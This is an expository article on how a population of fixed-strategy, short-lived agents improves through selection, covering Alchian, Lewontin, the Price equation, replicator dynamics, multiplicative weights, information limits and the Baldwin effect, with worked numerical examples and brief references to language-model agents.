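# Improving a population of short-lived agents by selection, without individual learning

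## How a population can improve while its members stay the same

A population can get better at a task even if none of its members changes. Individuals with different fixed ways of behaving attempt the task, the more successful ones leave more copies of themselves, and the rest disappear. In nature, this process is called natural selection. Breeders use it deliberately, as do programmers who evolve software or, more recently, written instructions for language models.

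In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian pictured thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Cars on the others soon run out of fuel, leaving traffic only on the road with petrol. Someone who saw only those cars might think their drivers had chosen wisely, when they were just lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the cars stranded there start up again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though every traveller stays on the same road.

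Alchian disputed the assumption that firms succeed because they calculate how to maximise profit. He argued that no firm can do that calculation under real uncertainty, and that firms can survive without it. Whether a firm stays in business depends on whether it makes a profit, not on why it acted as it did. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs hard.

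Survival may not show even that much. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if their heirs took over the game, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a hundred years proves little unless we know how many firms started out.

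The example of the travellers illustrates only removal, which is not enough for continuing improvement. No new travellers appear and nobody copies a successful route, so the population cannot improve further once all the remaining travellers are on the right road.

### What selection needs

An *agent* is an individual that acts on a strategy for a limited time, such as an organism, a robot, a program or a prompted language model. Its *strategy* is the heritable rule, prompt, code or set of weights that determines how it behaves. A *lifetime* runs from an agent's creation to its removal, and a *generation* is one round of trial, removal and replacement. An agent's *fitness* is the number of successors it leaves on average, which may differ from the number it actually leaves.

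*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) condenses Darwin's argument into three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could also be cultural. The agents don't have to compete for resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population.

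Suppose thirty agents each live for one round. Fifteen follow rule A, which solves the task 80 per cent of the time, and fifteen follow rule B, which solves it 40 per cent of the time. No agent can switch rules. Thirty newcomers then replace them, each inheriting its parent's rule, and an agent's expected number of offspring is proportional to its success rate. On average, the second generation has 20 agents with rule A and 10 with rule B, the third has 24 and 6, and the fourth has about 27 and 3. The population's success rate rises from 60 per cent to 67, 72 and then 76 per cent.

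Without variation, for example if all thirty agents follow rule B, the success rate stays at 40 per cent. Without inheritance, each newcomer is equally likely to get either rule. Agents with rule A still produce two-thirds of the newcomers, but half of those newcomers follow rule B, so the expected success rate is 60 per cent in every generation. If the experimenter picks parents at random, agents with rule A no longer have a reproductive advantage. The average success rate then has no tendency to rise, but it fluctuates by chance until one rule replaces the other, and that rule is as likely to be B as A. Biologists call these chance fluctuations *drift*.

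*From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) used simulations to examine what inheritance contributes, starting with 5,000 entities. Each had a fixed chance of surviving a time step, between 0 and 99 per cent. In one version, offspring got a random survival rate. Entities with the best rate became more common at first because they died less often, but their share levelled off near 5 per cent because their offspring did not inherit that rate. In another version, offspring had exactly their parent's rate, and the best type rapidly took over.

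Exact copying can never take the thirty agents past a success rate of 80 per cent, because none of them has a better rule. The population can improve further only if copying occasionally changes a rule. Such a change, called a *mutation*, can produce a rule with a success rate of 90 per cent, which can then spread.

### Where the knowledge is

By the fourth generation, about 27 of the 30 agents follow the better rule, though none of them has compared the two. The number of agents carrying a rule is evidence that the rule is good, and that evidence can't be found by examining a single agent. Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, uses the word "memory" for the way a change in a population's mix of types carries over into the next generation.

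Alchian showed that questioning the members of a population can give a misleading picture of how the population is changing. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells an investigator that their firm has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often. The average firm therefore ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital, although no firm has changed. An economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict this shift without assuming that any employer knows them.

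### Selection, learning and copying

At least three processes other than selection can raise a population's average performance, so a rise alone does not show that selection occurred. These processes differ in what changes during an agent's lifetime and in what a new agent starts with.

| Process | What changes during a lifetime | What a new agent starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Nothing | The parent's fixed strategy, perhaps with a mutation |
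| Learning that dies with the learner | The agent's behaviour | The strategy the parent itself started with |
| Learning whose results are inherited | The agent's behaviour | The strategy as the parent's experience has altered it |
| Copying between living agents | The agent's behaviour, taken over from others | An inherited strategy, which it can soon replace with a neighbour's |

Molecules cannot learn, so they are a clear example of selection alone. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants. When a substance that interferes with copying was present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The mixture could thus become resistant without any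 individual molecule changing. Language model agents can also be unable to learn. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have no memory, get no feedback and do not know the payment rule.

*The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution* (Marriott and Chebib, 2014) describes a simulation that tracks inherited and learned behavior separately. Its agents gather resources, at most 50 units a day. Each agent has an inherited set of daily plans that stays fixed for life and a working copy that it can change by trial. Offspring receive only the inherited set, with mutations. By day 1,500, in a population whose members could learn on their own, the best agents gathered an average of 45 units a day, while the best inherited plans were worth 30. What an agent learned was lost when it died, so each newborn had to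 make up the difference through its own learning.

What agents learn can also pass to the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game of repeated donations, and only the top half survived each generation. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, new agents received advice from the survivors before writing their strategies, so they could start with something an older agent had worked out. Selection also operates here, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the advice. Whether a language-model agent's learning outlives it can depend on a small detail of procedure. An agent that rewrites its own prompt has learned something, but the next generation inherits the lesson only if the operator copies the rewritten version.

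In another population in Marriott and Chebib's simulation, living agents met, pooled their best working plans and each kept the best of the pool. Their best plans reached 48 units by day 1,500, while inherited plans were still worth only 30. A plan could outlive the agent that found it because others had already copied it. Alchian saw the same copying among firms, which imitate the visible habits of successful rivals. Firms often copy badly, and some of their errors are improvements, so faulty imitation introduces new variants, as mutation does.

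### Why a short lifetime matters

A short-lived agent has little to learn from. Suppose an agent can make only two attempts and tries rule A once and rule B once, with the success rates given earlier. A succeeds and B fails 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6), the two rules tie 44 per cent of the time, and the worse rule looks better 8 per cent of the time. Even if the agent identifies the better rule, it has no attempts left to use it. Selection draws on results from the whole population, including those of agents that no longer exist.

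Alchian gave a related reason to doubt individual trial and error. It works only if an agent can compare the outcomes of different actions, and if every step toward the best action is an improvement. A changing environment prevents the comparison, because an action's past result no longer predicts how it would do today. "Trial and error becomes survival or death," Alchian wrote. Whether selection is better than individual learning depends not only on how long agents live but also on how fast they learn and how much they give up for each trial.

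Short lifetimes also mean frequent replacement, so more rounds of selection fit in a given time. Reproducing sooner can itself be an advantage. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives an example in which every individual splits into two, but one type does so faster than the other. If the fast type takes one day and the slow type two, then from equal beginnings the fast type outnumbers the slow one 32 to 1 after ten days, even though both leave exactly two offspring. Successors per lifetime are therefore a reliable measure of fitness only when all agents live equally long. When lifetimes differ, successors have to be counted per unit of time.

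Lewontin's conditions don't require a short life, and selection also acts on very long-lived things. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen, is a single organism thousands of years old that keeps sending up new trunks from its roots. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) treats the grove's shape as a product of selection. Trunks last longer where the soil is good and animals graze little. The grove covers about 40 hectares, but new trunks come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so good ground gradually fills with trees. If new trunks could come up anywhere in the grove, the gains would not build up.

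### Which conditions are strictly necessary

Arthur uses cases like Pando to argue that Lewontin's conditions describe one kind of *cumulative selection*, a more general process that requires neither a population nor reproduction. It also has three conditions: some feature of a system varies at random over time, some states of the system last longer than others, and the present state lasts about as long as recent states did, which Arthur calls memory.

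The argument rests on the example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, which someone spins once a second, trying to spell a particular phrase. Spinning every wheel afresh each time takes 26²³ attempts on average, or about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order. In general, with *L* letters to find and a chance *p* of getting the next one right at each step, the ordered search takes *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) steps on average. Without keeping correct letters, even a billion people making a billion independent guesses each could expect to find a phrase of at most 12 letters.

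The lock reaches a result that blind guessing would never find, even though it has no offspring. The search therefore doesn't require reproduction, but it does require a mechanism that holds correct letters in place. Arthur shows that if correct letters slip too often, the search becomes random again.

Other writers relax different conditions. Bourrat drops reproduction, citing Van Valen's remark that beaches consist mostly of quartz because the other minerals in granite weather away sooner. Arthur regards this as a sieve, because it sorts a fixed stock and creates nothing. By that standard, Alchian's travellers are in a sieve too. Bourrat also grants that complex adaptations are almost impossible in a population that only loses members. In *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, Papale (2020) requires only population-level memory and differences in fitness for a minimal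 kind of selection, but also requires a supply of new members for selection to produce adaptations. Like Charbonneau, Papale does not require the new members to have identifiable parents.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply that the supposed examples of selection without reproduction do have parents. Charbonneau had cited prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way, arguing that cells build the protein and existing prions contribute no material to it. Zhang and Li answer that the old prion is a parent because it passes its shape to the new one. They limit their case to biology and say the real disagreement is over whether complex, cumulative adaptation requires reproduction, since most parties accept that simple sorting does not.

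All sides agree that selection requires variation, differences in how well variants last or multiply, and some carry-over from one round to the next. They disagree about whether it also requires reproduction and the resemblance of each offspring to a particular parent. This disagreement matters little for agents that people create and replace. Because these agents are short-lived, new ones are needed, and copying strategies both supplies them and preserves strategies from one round to the next.

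Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not guarantee that a population will change. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a population of six, three of height 1 and three of height 2. Five of them leave one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, which has height 2, leaves four offspring of height 2 and three of height 1. Height varies, and taller parents have more offspring and taller offspring on average. Yet the mean height stays at 1.5, because the parent with the most offspring passes on its height less reliably than the others. An agent whose strategy works well but is copied poorly would hold a population back in the same way. The Price equation separates this effect from the effect of selection.

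## Calculating the gain from one round of selection

The Price equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. One comes from differences in how many successors agents leave, and the other comes from differences between agents and their successors. George Price published the equation in 1970 and meant it to apply to every kind of selection, not only the selection of genes.

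*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation from a few definitions. Each agent in a generation belongs to one type, and *i* stands for any one of these types.

- *q*ᵢ is the share of agents that belong to type *i*.
- *w*ᵢ is the fitness of type *i*, and *w̄* is the average fitness in the population.
- *z*ᵢ is the type's value for some trait, such as height or success rate, and *z̄* is the population average.
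- *q*ᵢ′ is the share of the next generation that descends from type *i*, which equals *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄*.
- *z*ᵢ′ is the average trait value of those descendants, and Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ is the change from parent to offspring.

A newcomer counts towards its parent's type even if a mutation has made it different. With Σ for a sum over all types, the change in the average trait is

Δ*z̄* = Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ − Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

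Adding and subtracting Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ, then regrouping, gives

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ

In the first sum only the shares change, and in the second only the trait values. Replacing *q*ᵢ′ with *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄* turns the first sum into (Σ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − *w̄z̄*)/*w̄*. The part in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. The same replacement turns the second sum into an average of *w*Δ*z* over all parents, written E(*w*Δ*z*), divided by *w̄*. The result is the Price equation:

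Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

In Godfrey-Smith's population of six, taller parents have more offspring, but mean height stays at 1.5 because the two terms cancel. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and height is 0.5, so selection alone would raise the mean by 0.25. But the parent with the most offspring has height 2, and its seven offspring average only 11/7, which lowers the mean by 0.25.

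### Three strategies over several generations

Suppose a population has three strategies, which succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time. A third of the agents start with each strategy, and agents leave successors in proportion to their success rate. Multiplying every fitness by the same number does not change the gain given by the equation, so the success rate can be used as the fitness, *w*. The success rate is also the trait of interest, *z*, so the covariance of *w* and *z* is the variance of the success rate.

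The mean success rate is 0.50. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. If copying is exact, the second term is zero and the gain is 0.06/0.50 = 0.12, which raises the mean to 0.62. Selection thus raises mean fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness, and Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is a version of this result.

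| Generation | Share with 20% strategy | Share with 50% strategy | Share with 80% strategy | Mean success, exact copying | Mean success, faulty copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.688 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.194 | 0.794 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.132 | 0.865 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

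(The shares are those under exact copying.)

The gains shrink because selection uses up the variation it depends on. As the weaker strategies disappear, the variance falls from 0.06 to 0.046 in the second generation, so the next gain is 0.046/0.62, or about 0.07, and the one after that is 0.04. As with the thirty agents earlier, the average cannot rise above the score of the best strategy present, which here is 0.80.

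Now suppose copying is faulty, and every newcomer's success rate is 0.05 lower than its parent's. This is *mutation bias*, a tendency of the copying process to push a trait one way without any selection. It makes the second term of the Price equation −0.05 in every round. The population gains 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 in the first round and 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 in the second. In the third, selection adds only 0.044, less than the 0.05 lost in copying, so the mean starts to fall. Descendants of the best agents are still spreading, but they now succeed only 70 per cent of the time.

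Mutations can also raise mean fitness, and the second term depends on their average effect. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, writes the change in mean fitness as Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(*w*τ)/*w̄*, where τ is the average effect on fitness of the mutations that can arise from a given type, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Iacovacci argues that the mutation term measures a causal effect if the environment stays the same, agents don't affect one another's fitness, and mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful. A language model asked to improve a prompt would break the last condition because it would try to make useful changes.

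Without such assumptions, the second term is a remainder. As Frank stresses, it includes everything apart from differences in the number of successors. It therefore includes any gain that arises because the task becomes easier between generations or because agents pass on something they have learned. The first term is also not proof that a trait helped its bearers. When it is calculated from actual rather than expected numbers of successors, even choosing parents by lottery usually produces some covariance by chance.

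Critics including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen call the equation a tautology that doesn't explain how a population works. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but thinks separating the two terms is useful, as splitting a total variance into components is in statistics. The equation also can't predict many rounds ahead from a mean and a variance, because that requires the full list of strategies and their shares. Suppose 60 per cent of agents succeed 70 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 20 per cent of the time. The mean is again 0.50 and the variance 0.06, so the first round again raises the mean to 0.62. But the second raises it only to 0.67, and it can't go above 0.70.

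### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders can measure how an animal performs but not directly what it will pass on. To predict the result of selection, they use the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average score of the parents minus the average score of their whole generation. The response, *R*, is the average score of the offspring minus the average score of the parents' whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the proportion of a parent's advantage in score that its offspring have on average.

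Suppose each agent in the three-strategy population makes one attempt, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the experimenter copies only agents that succeeded. The average score is 0.50 and every parent scored 1, so *S* is 0.50. The scores have a variance of 0.25. Differences between strategies account for 0.06 of that and luck accounts for the rest, so heritability is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24. The predicted response is 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.12, the same gain as before.

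An experimenter who doesn't know the success rates can estimate heritability by running one round and dividing the response by the selection differential. The experimenter can then use this estimate to predict the effect of a different selection rule. For example, if half the parents came from the successful agents and half were chosen at random from the whole population, *S* would be 0.25 and the response would be 0.06.

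The estimate soon goes out of date, because by the second generation the strategies are more alike and heritability has fallen to 0.19. The breeder's equation also has no term for mutation bias, so with the faulty copying described above, its first prediction would be 0.05 too high.

### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

If copying is exact, descendants of a type also belong to that type. The formula for *q*ᵢ′ then gives each strategy's share in the next generation. With *x*ᵢ for the share of strategy *i*, this is the discrete replicator equation:

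*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄*

The gain from one round can be used to calculate how long a strategy takes to spread. In each round, the ratio of agents with the 80 per cent strategy to agents with the 50 per cent strategy grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Starting from equal shares, the 80 per cent strategy makes up more than 95 per cent of the population after seven rounds.

The replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses in light of new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's *prior*, its probability before the new evidence, by its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then divides each product by the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches a strategy's share to the prior, its fitness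 to the likelihood, mean fitness to that sum, and the strategy's next share to the revised probability.

Suppose someone picks an agent at random from the first generation and sees it succeed once. Each of the three strategies has a prior probability of one-third, and their likelihoods of success are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the revised probabilities that the agent has each strategy are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. These equal the strategies' shares in the second generation. If the agent had succeeded twice in a row, the probabilities would be 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688, which equal the shares in the third generation.

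No agent in this comparison reasons about probabilities, because the replicator equation updates only the population's shares. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes the comparison from models in which the players themselves use Bayes' rule to predict what an opponent will do.

The shares also converge on something different from an investigator's beliefs. If the agent under observation has the 50 per cent strategy, an investigator who records both successes and failures will eventually conclude that it does. But selection always moves the population towards the 80 per cent strategy, because reproduction in proportion to success works as if every observation were a success. Shalizi, who noticed the likeness independently of Harper, showed in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009)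 that Bayesian updating is a special case of the replicator equation, but this does not mean that every process governed by the equation is inference.

### The multiplicative weights algorithm

Computer scientists use almost the same rule for a decision maker who repeatedly chooses among several options. The multiplicative weights algorithm gives each option a probability. After each round, it multiplies that probability by 1 + ε*g*, where *g* is the option's payoff and ε sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the replicator equation with 1 + ε*g* as fitness. *Making the most of potential* points out that as ε grows without limit, the 1 becomes negligible and fitness becomes proportional to payoff.

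The step size thus sets the strength of selection. With the three success rates as payoffs and ε = 0.1, the best strategy's share rises from 33.3 to 34.3 per cent in one round. It would rise to 53.3 per cent if strategies reproduced in proportion to their success. When payoffs vary from round to round, small steps give the decision maker a long-run average payoff nearly as good as that of the best single option. *Game changing mutation* cautions that, in the setting where this guarantee holds, the algorithm is not a discrete approximation of the standard continuous replicator dynamics. The guarantee therefore does not give a reason to expect good results from a population under strong selection.

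The best-known claim linking evolution to multiplicative weights concerns sexual reproduction. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues showed that the equations of population genetics match a repeated game between genes when selection is weak, meaning that all fitnesses are close together. Each gene is a player, its variants are the options, and all players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. Each gene updates the frequencies of its variants by multiplicative weights. An earlier version, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), explains that selection without sex favours the best combination of variants, but sexual reproduction keeps breaking combinations up, so selection favours variants that do well on average across many different combinations.

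For agents that copy a whole strategy from one parent, the match is simpler and was already known. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, note that such a population behaves like a single player using the algorithm, however many genes there are. They also extend the sexual case to selection of any strength. In doing so, they drop Chastain and colleagues' assumption that variants of different genes occur independently, because the population's dynamics violate it.

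Meir and Parkes disagreed more sharply with Chastain and colleagues about diversity. Chastain and colleagues had proposed that the algorithm maximises a trade-off between accumulated performance and entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, and that this might help explain why evolution preserves variety. Meir and Parkes replied that the supposed maximum follows simply from the population settling down, whichever state it settles in. The trade-off does little to protect variety, as the three-strategy population shows by ending up with practically one strategy.

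### Where the match ends

None of these update rules can introduce a new strategy, because a share of zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero. For the same reason, Bayesian updating never raises the probability of a hypothesis whose prior was zero. Mutation can introduce a strategy because it moves some of one strategy's share to others, including those that had none.

With mutation, a generation no longer corresponds to one application of Bayes' rule. Iacovacci credits this result to Akyıldız, whose *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) likens mutation to a step in tracking a hidden quantity that can change between observations, namely predicting how the quantity may have moved before using the next observation. Iacovacci prefers to compare each mutation to a small experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case.

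The match also fails when an agent's fitness depends on what other agents do. For example, a strategy that succeeds by exploiting others may do worse as it spreads. The replicator equation allows fitness to depend on every strategy's share of the population, but a hypothesis's likelihood, as Harper notes, does not depend on how probable its rivals are. Finally, the equations describe very large populations, and in a small one drift can eliminate even the best strategy.

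### Copying from better-scoring neighbours

A population can follow nearly the same mathematics when its members live on and copy one another. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models crowds of simple robots. Each robot has a policy, such as a number that sets how strongly it responds to a push, and a memory that averages its recent experience. A formula turns the memory into a score. When two neighbours compare scores, one becomes the teacher and the other copies its policy and memory. The robot with the higher score is more likely to be the teacher. Small random changes to the policies act as mutation.

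No robot improves its policy through its own trial and error. Jung and colleagues point out that copying resembles a death followed by a birth, because one policy loses a carrier and another gains one. The average policy changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between policy and score, which corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation.

If the expected score falls with the squared distance from the best policy, the average policy approaches the best one at a speed proportional to the variance of the policies, which Jung and colleagues call "diversity". Without mutation, copying uses up this diversity, and progress becomes very slow. Once the process is well under way, reducing the remaining distance to a tenth takes about ten times as long as the whole process has taken so far.

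Mutation keeps some diversity in the population but leaves policies scattered around the best one. In the theory, the final diversity and the speed at which the population closes in on the best policy at the end are both proportional to the square root of the mutation rate. Cutting that rate to a quarter therefore halves the final diversity but doubles the time needed. Copying more often reduces both. These results assume that small differences in score only weakly affect who copies whom, whereas in many real robot swarms agents almost always copy the best performer.

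The theory also shows how noise can shift the result. In one model, the robots have a target drift speed of 2, and their score falls with the square of the error. Robots that respond more strongly to the push move faster but also more erratically. The average penalty is the squared error of the average speed plus the variance of the remembered speed. When the push has a force of 1, the temperature is 0.1 and the memory rate is 1, a robot that averages 2 has a penalty of 0.2, all from variance. A robot that averages 1.95 has a lower penalty, 0.1975, so the population settles at that speed, slightly below the target. Simulations with 2,000 robots agreed closely with the theory.

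In the three-strategy example, luck has no such effect because reproduction is proportional to success and only the average counts. A squared penalty also favours consistency. When copying was fast compared with the robots' memory, the population ended up even further from the target. Copying speed no longer had this additional effect when students copied only the teacher's policy and kept their own memories. The policy a population settles on can therefore depend on whether a copy takes over its teacher's memory.

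## Choosing between selection and learning within a lifetime

Selection works on agents that never learn, but many agents can learn, and a designer then has to decide how much to rely on each process. Five questions help with the choice:

1. Can an agent change its behaviour while it is running? If not, all improvement has to happen between lifetimes.
2. How much feedback does an agent get before its removal? An agent that gets a single score at the end of its life cannot use it, but selection can.
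3. How fast do conditions change? Selection can build in a behaviour that stays useful for many generations. If the best behaviour differs from one lifetime to the next, agents have to work it out for themselves.
4. How many agents can run at once? Members of a population can make their attempts side by side, whereas a learner has to finish one attempt before it can use the result in the next.
5. What does a failure cost? Under selection, agents with poor strategies keep failing until their lineages die out.

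Running many agents at once saves time but can lead to more failures. In the first four generations of the thirty-agent population described earlier, the agents make 120 attempts and fail about 38 times. A single long-lived agent could instead make all 120 attempts, testing each rule ten times and then sticking to the one that did better. It would fail only about 29 times, but it would need 120 rounds, while the population needs four. The population is the better choice if time is short and a failed attempt does little harm, and the learner is better if each failure does damage.

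Comparisons between selection and learning within a lifetime have to count attempts, not just generations. In one experiment with evolvable robots, the robots that learned made 30 times as many attempts as those that did not.

### The information limit

One *bit* is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If an experimenter keeps a fraction *f* of the agents as parents, the choice of each parent carries at most log₂(1/*f*) bits. Keeping half gives at most one bit per generation, keeping a quarter gives at most two, and keeping one in a thousand gives at most about ten.

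This limit follows from a formula that Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use for the "cost of selection". Let *r*ᵢ stand for the relative fitness of strategy *i*, *w*ᵢ/*w̄*. Selection changes the chance of picking a parent with that strategy from its share, *q*ᵢ, to *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. The cost measures the difference between these two sets of chances in bits:

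*C* = Σ*q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ log₂ *r*ᵢ

If only a fraction *f* of the agents reproduce, and all of them equally, no strategy can have an *r*ᵢ above 1/*f*, so *C* can't exceed log₂(1/*f*). It is usually much smaller. In the three-strategy population that reproduces in proportion to success, the first round of selection amounts to 0.19 bits.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives an example in which two parents have 16 children, two of whom survive to breed. It calls the resulting log₂(16/2) = 3 bits the speed limit on evolution. This is too strict as a general rule because it limits the choice of one parent, and a population of *N* asexual agents involves *N* such choices per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information accumulated in the population's make-up can grow by up to *N* times the cost of selection.

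Populations approach this higher limit only when selection is weak. If selection is so strong that one variant takes over in a single generation, the population accumulates just one bit of information for each bit of the cost of selection. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals each had 1,000 genes that recombined freely. Selection maintained 88 bits of information at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Selection barely affected any single gene, but together the genes shifted the trait a long way.

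Agents that copy a whole strategy from one parent can't use recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents. The physicist David MacKay analysed a model in which half of the offspring survive each generation. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit of information per generation. With recombination, the gain can be of the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of genes. MacKay's result assumes that each gene adds to fitness separately, which critics consider unrealistic for living things.

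Feedback during a lifetime can carry much more information than selection, but the agent needs a way to use it. A decision to keep or remove an agent carries at most one bit about that agent. An agent that finds out after each of 100 steps whether it succeeded can receive up to 100 bits in one life. The total is smaller when the results are predictable. At a constant success rate of 80 per cent, for example, each result carries 0.72 bits on average.

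### When partial solutions earn nothing

Selection can also fail because scores don't improve as strategies get closer to the right one. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied which rules can evolve when selection depends only on overall scores. In Valiant's model, a population tests a limited number of slightly altered versions of its current rule on a limited number of cases. It moves to a version that scores clearly better or, otherwise, to one that scores about as well. Valiant calls a class of rules *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to the right rule without the number of generations, variants or test cases growing explosively with the size of the problem.

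"And" rules, which require every input on a list to be on, and "or" rules, which require at least one, are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Parity rules, which ask whether an odd number of the inputs on a list are on, are not evolvable. A list with a single mistake gives the right answer in exactly half of all cases, the same as a list that is mostly wrong, so the scores don't indicate which list is closer to the correct one. A learner that sees the correct answer to each case can still find the list by solving a set of equations. Every evolvable class is learnable from examples, but parity shows that the reverse is not true.

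Learning can help selection with problems of this kind, even if offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this in a simulation of agents with small neural networks. Each network has 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene, and only one arrangement of them brings any benefit. A gene of 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? gives the agent a switch it can set itself. On every trial, the agent sets all its switches at random. If this produces the right network, the agent recognises it and keeps those settings for the rest of its life.

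Suchorzewski and Korzeń, in *Programmed death theory revised with artificial evolution*, give the settings in numbers. There are 1,000 agents, and each lives for 1,000 trials. At the start, on average, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. An agent's fitness is

1 + 19*n*/1,000

where *n* is the number of trials left when it finds the right arrangement. Fitness is thus 20 for an agent that succeeds at once and 1 for an agent that never succeeds. Agents become parents in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring combines the genes of two parents. The offspring inherit the ? genes but not the switch settings.

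Without learning, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements of the 20 genes, or about a million, and an agent with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan report that a population without learning never solved the problem. Even if an agent had all the right genes, mating would break up the combination, so it would leave fewer than one equally good offspring on average.

With learning, agents benefit from partial solutions. An agent with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per trial, and so a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within its lifetime. An agent with 15 correct genes and five switches needs only 32 trials on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4. No switch can make up for a wrong gene, but about three of the first 1,000 agents have no wrong genes, and the chance that at least one of these succeeds in the first generation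 is a little over 40 per cent. Once an agent succeeds, its genes start to spread, and selection favours offspring with more correct genes. The simulated population solved the problem with far fewer than a million agents.

Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*. Learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless, subset of the required genes" (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). The effect weakens when few switches remain. Five switches reduce an agent's fitness only from 20 to about 19.4, so there is little selection for replacing the last few with correct genes.

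Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. They thought the effect would be of little interest where fitness already rises smoothly towards the best strategy. The agents must also be able to recognise success, and the simulation does not explain how that ability arises.

### How long agents should live

Suchorzewski and Korzeń repeated the simulation, with a little mutation added, in separate populations with lifetimes from 4 to 16,384 trials. Every population ran for 65,536 time steps, so those with shorter lifetimes had more generations. Adaptation was fastest with a lifetime of about 128 trials. Agents with much shorter lives had little time to find the answer, while the longest lifetime allowed only four generations. When each generation took another 100 steps to grow up, the best lifetime rose to about 256 trials.

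In another model, Suchorzewski and Korzeń removed learning and changed about one of the target's 20 positions at each step. Shorter lives were now always better. Agents that lived for one step matched 64 per cent of the target on average, while those that lived for 16 steps matched 54 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

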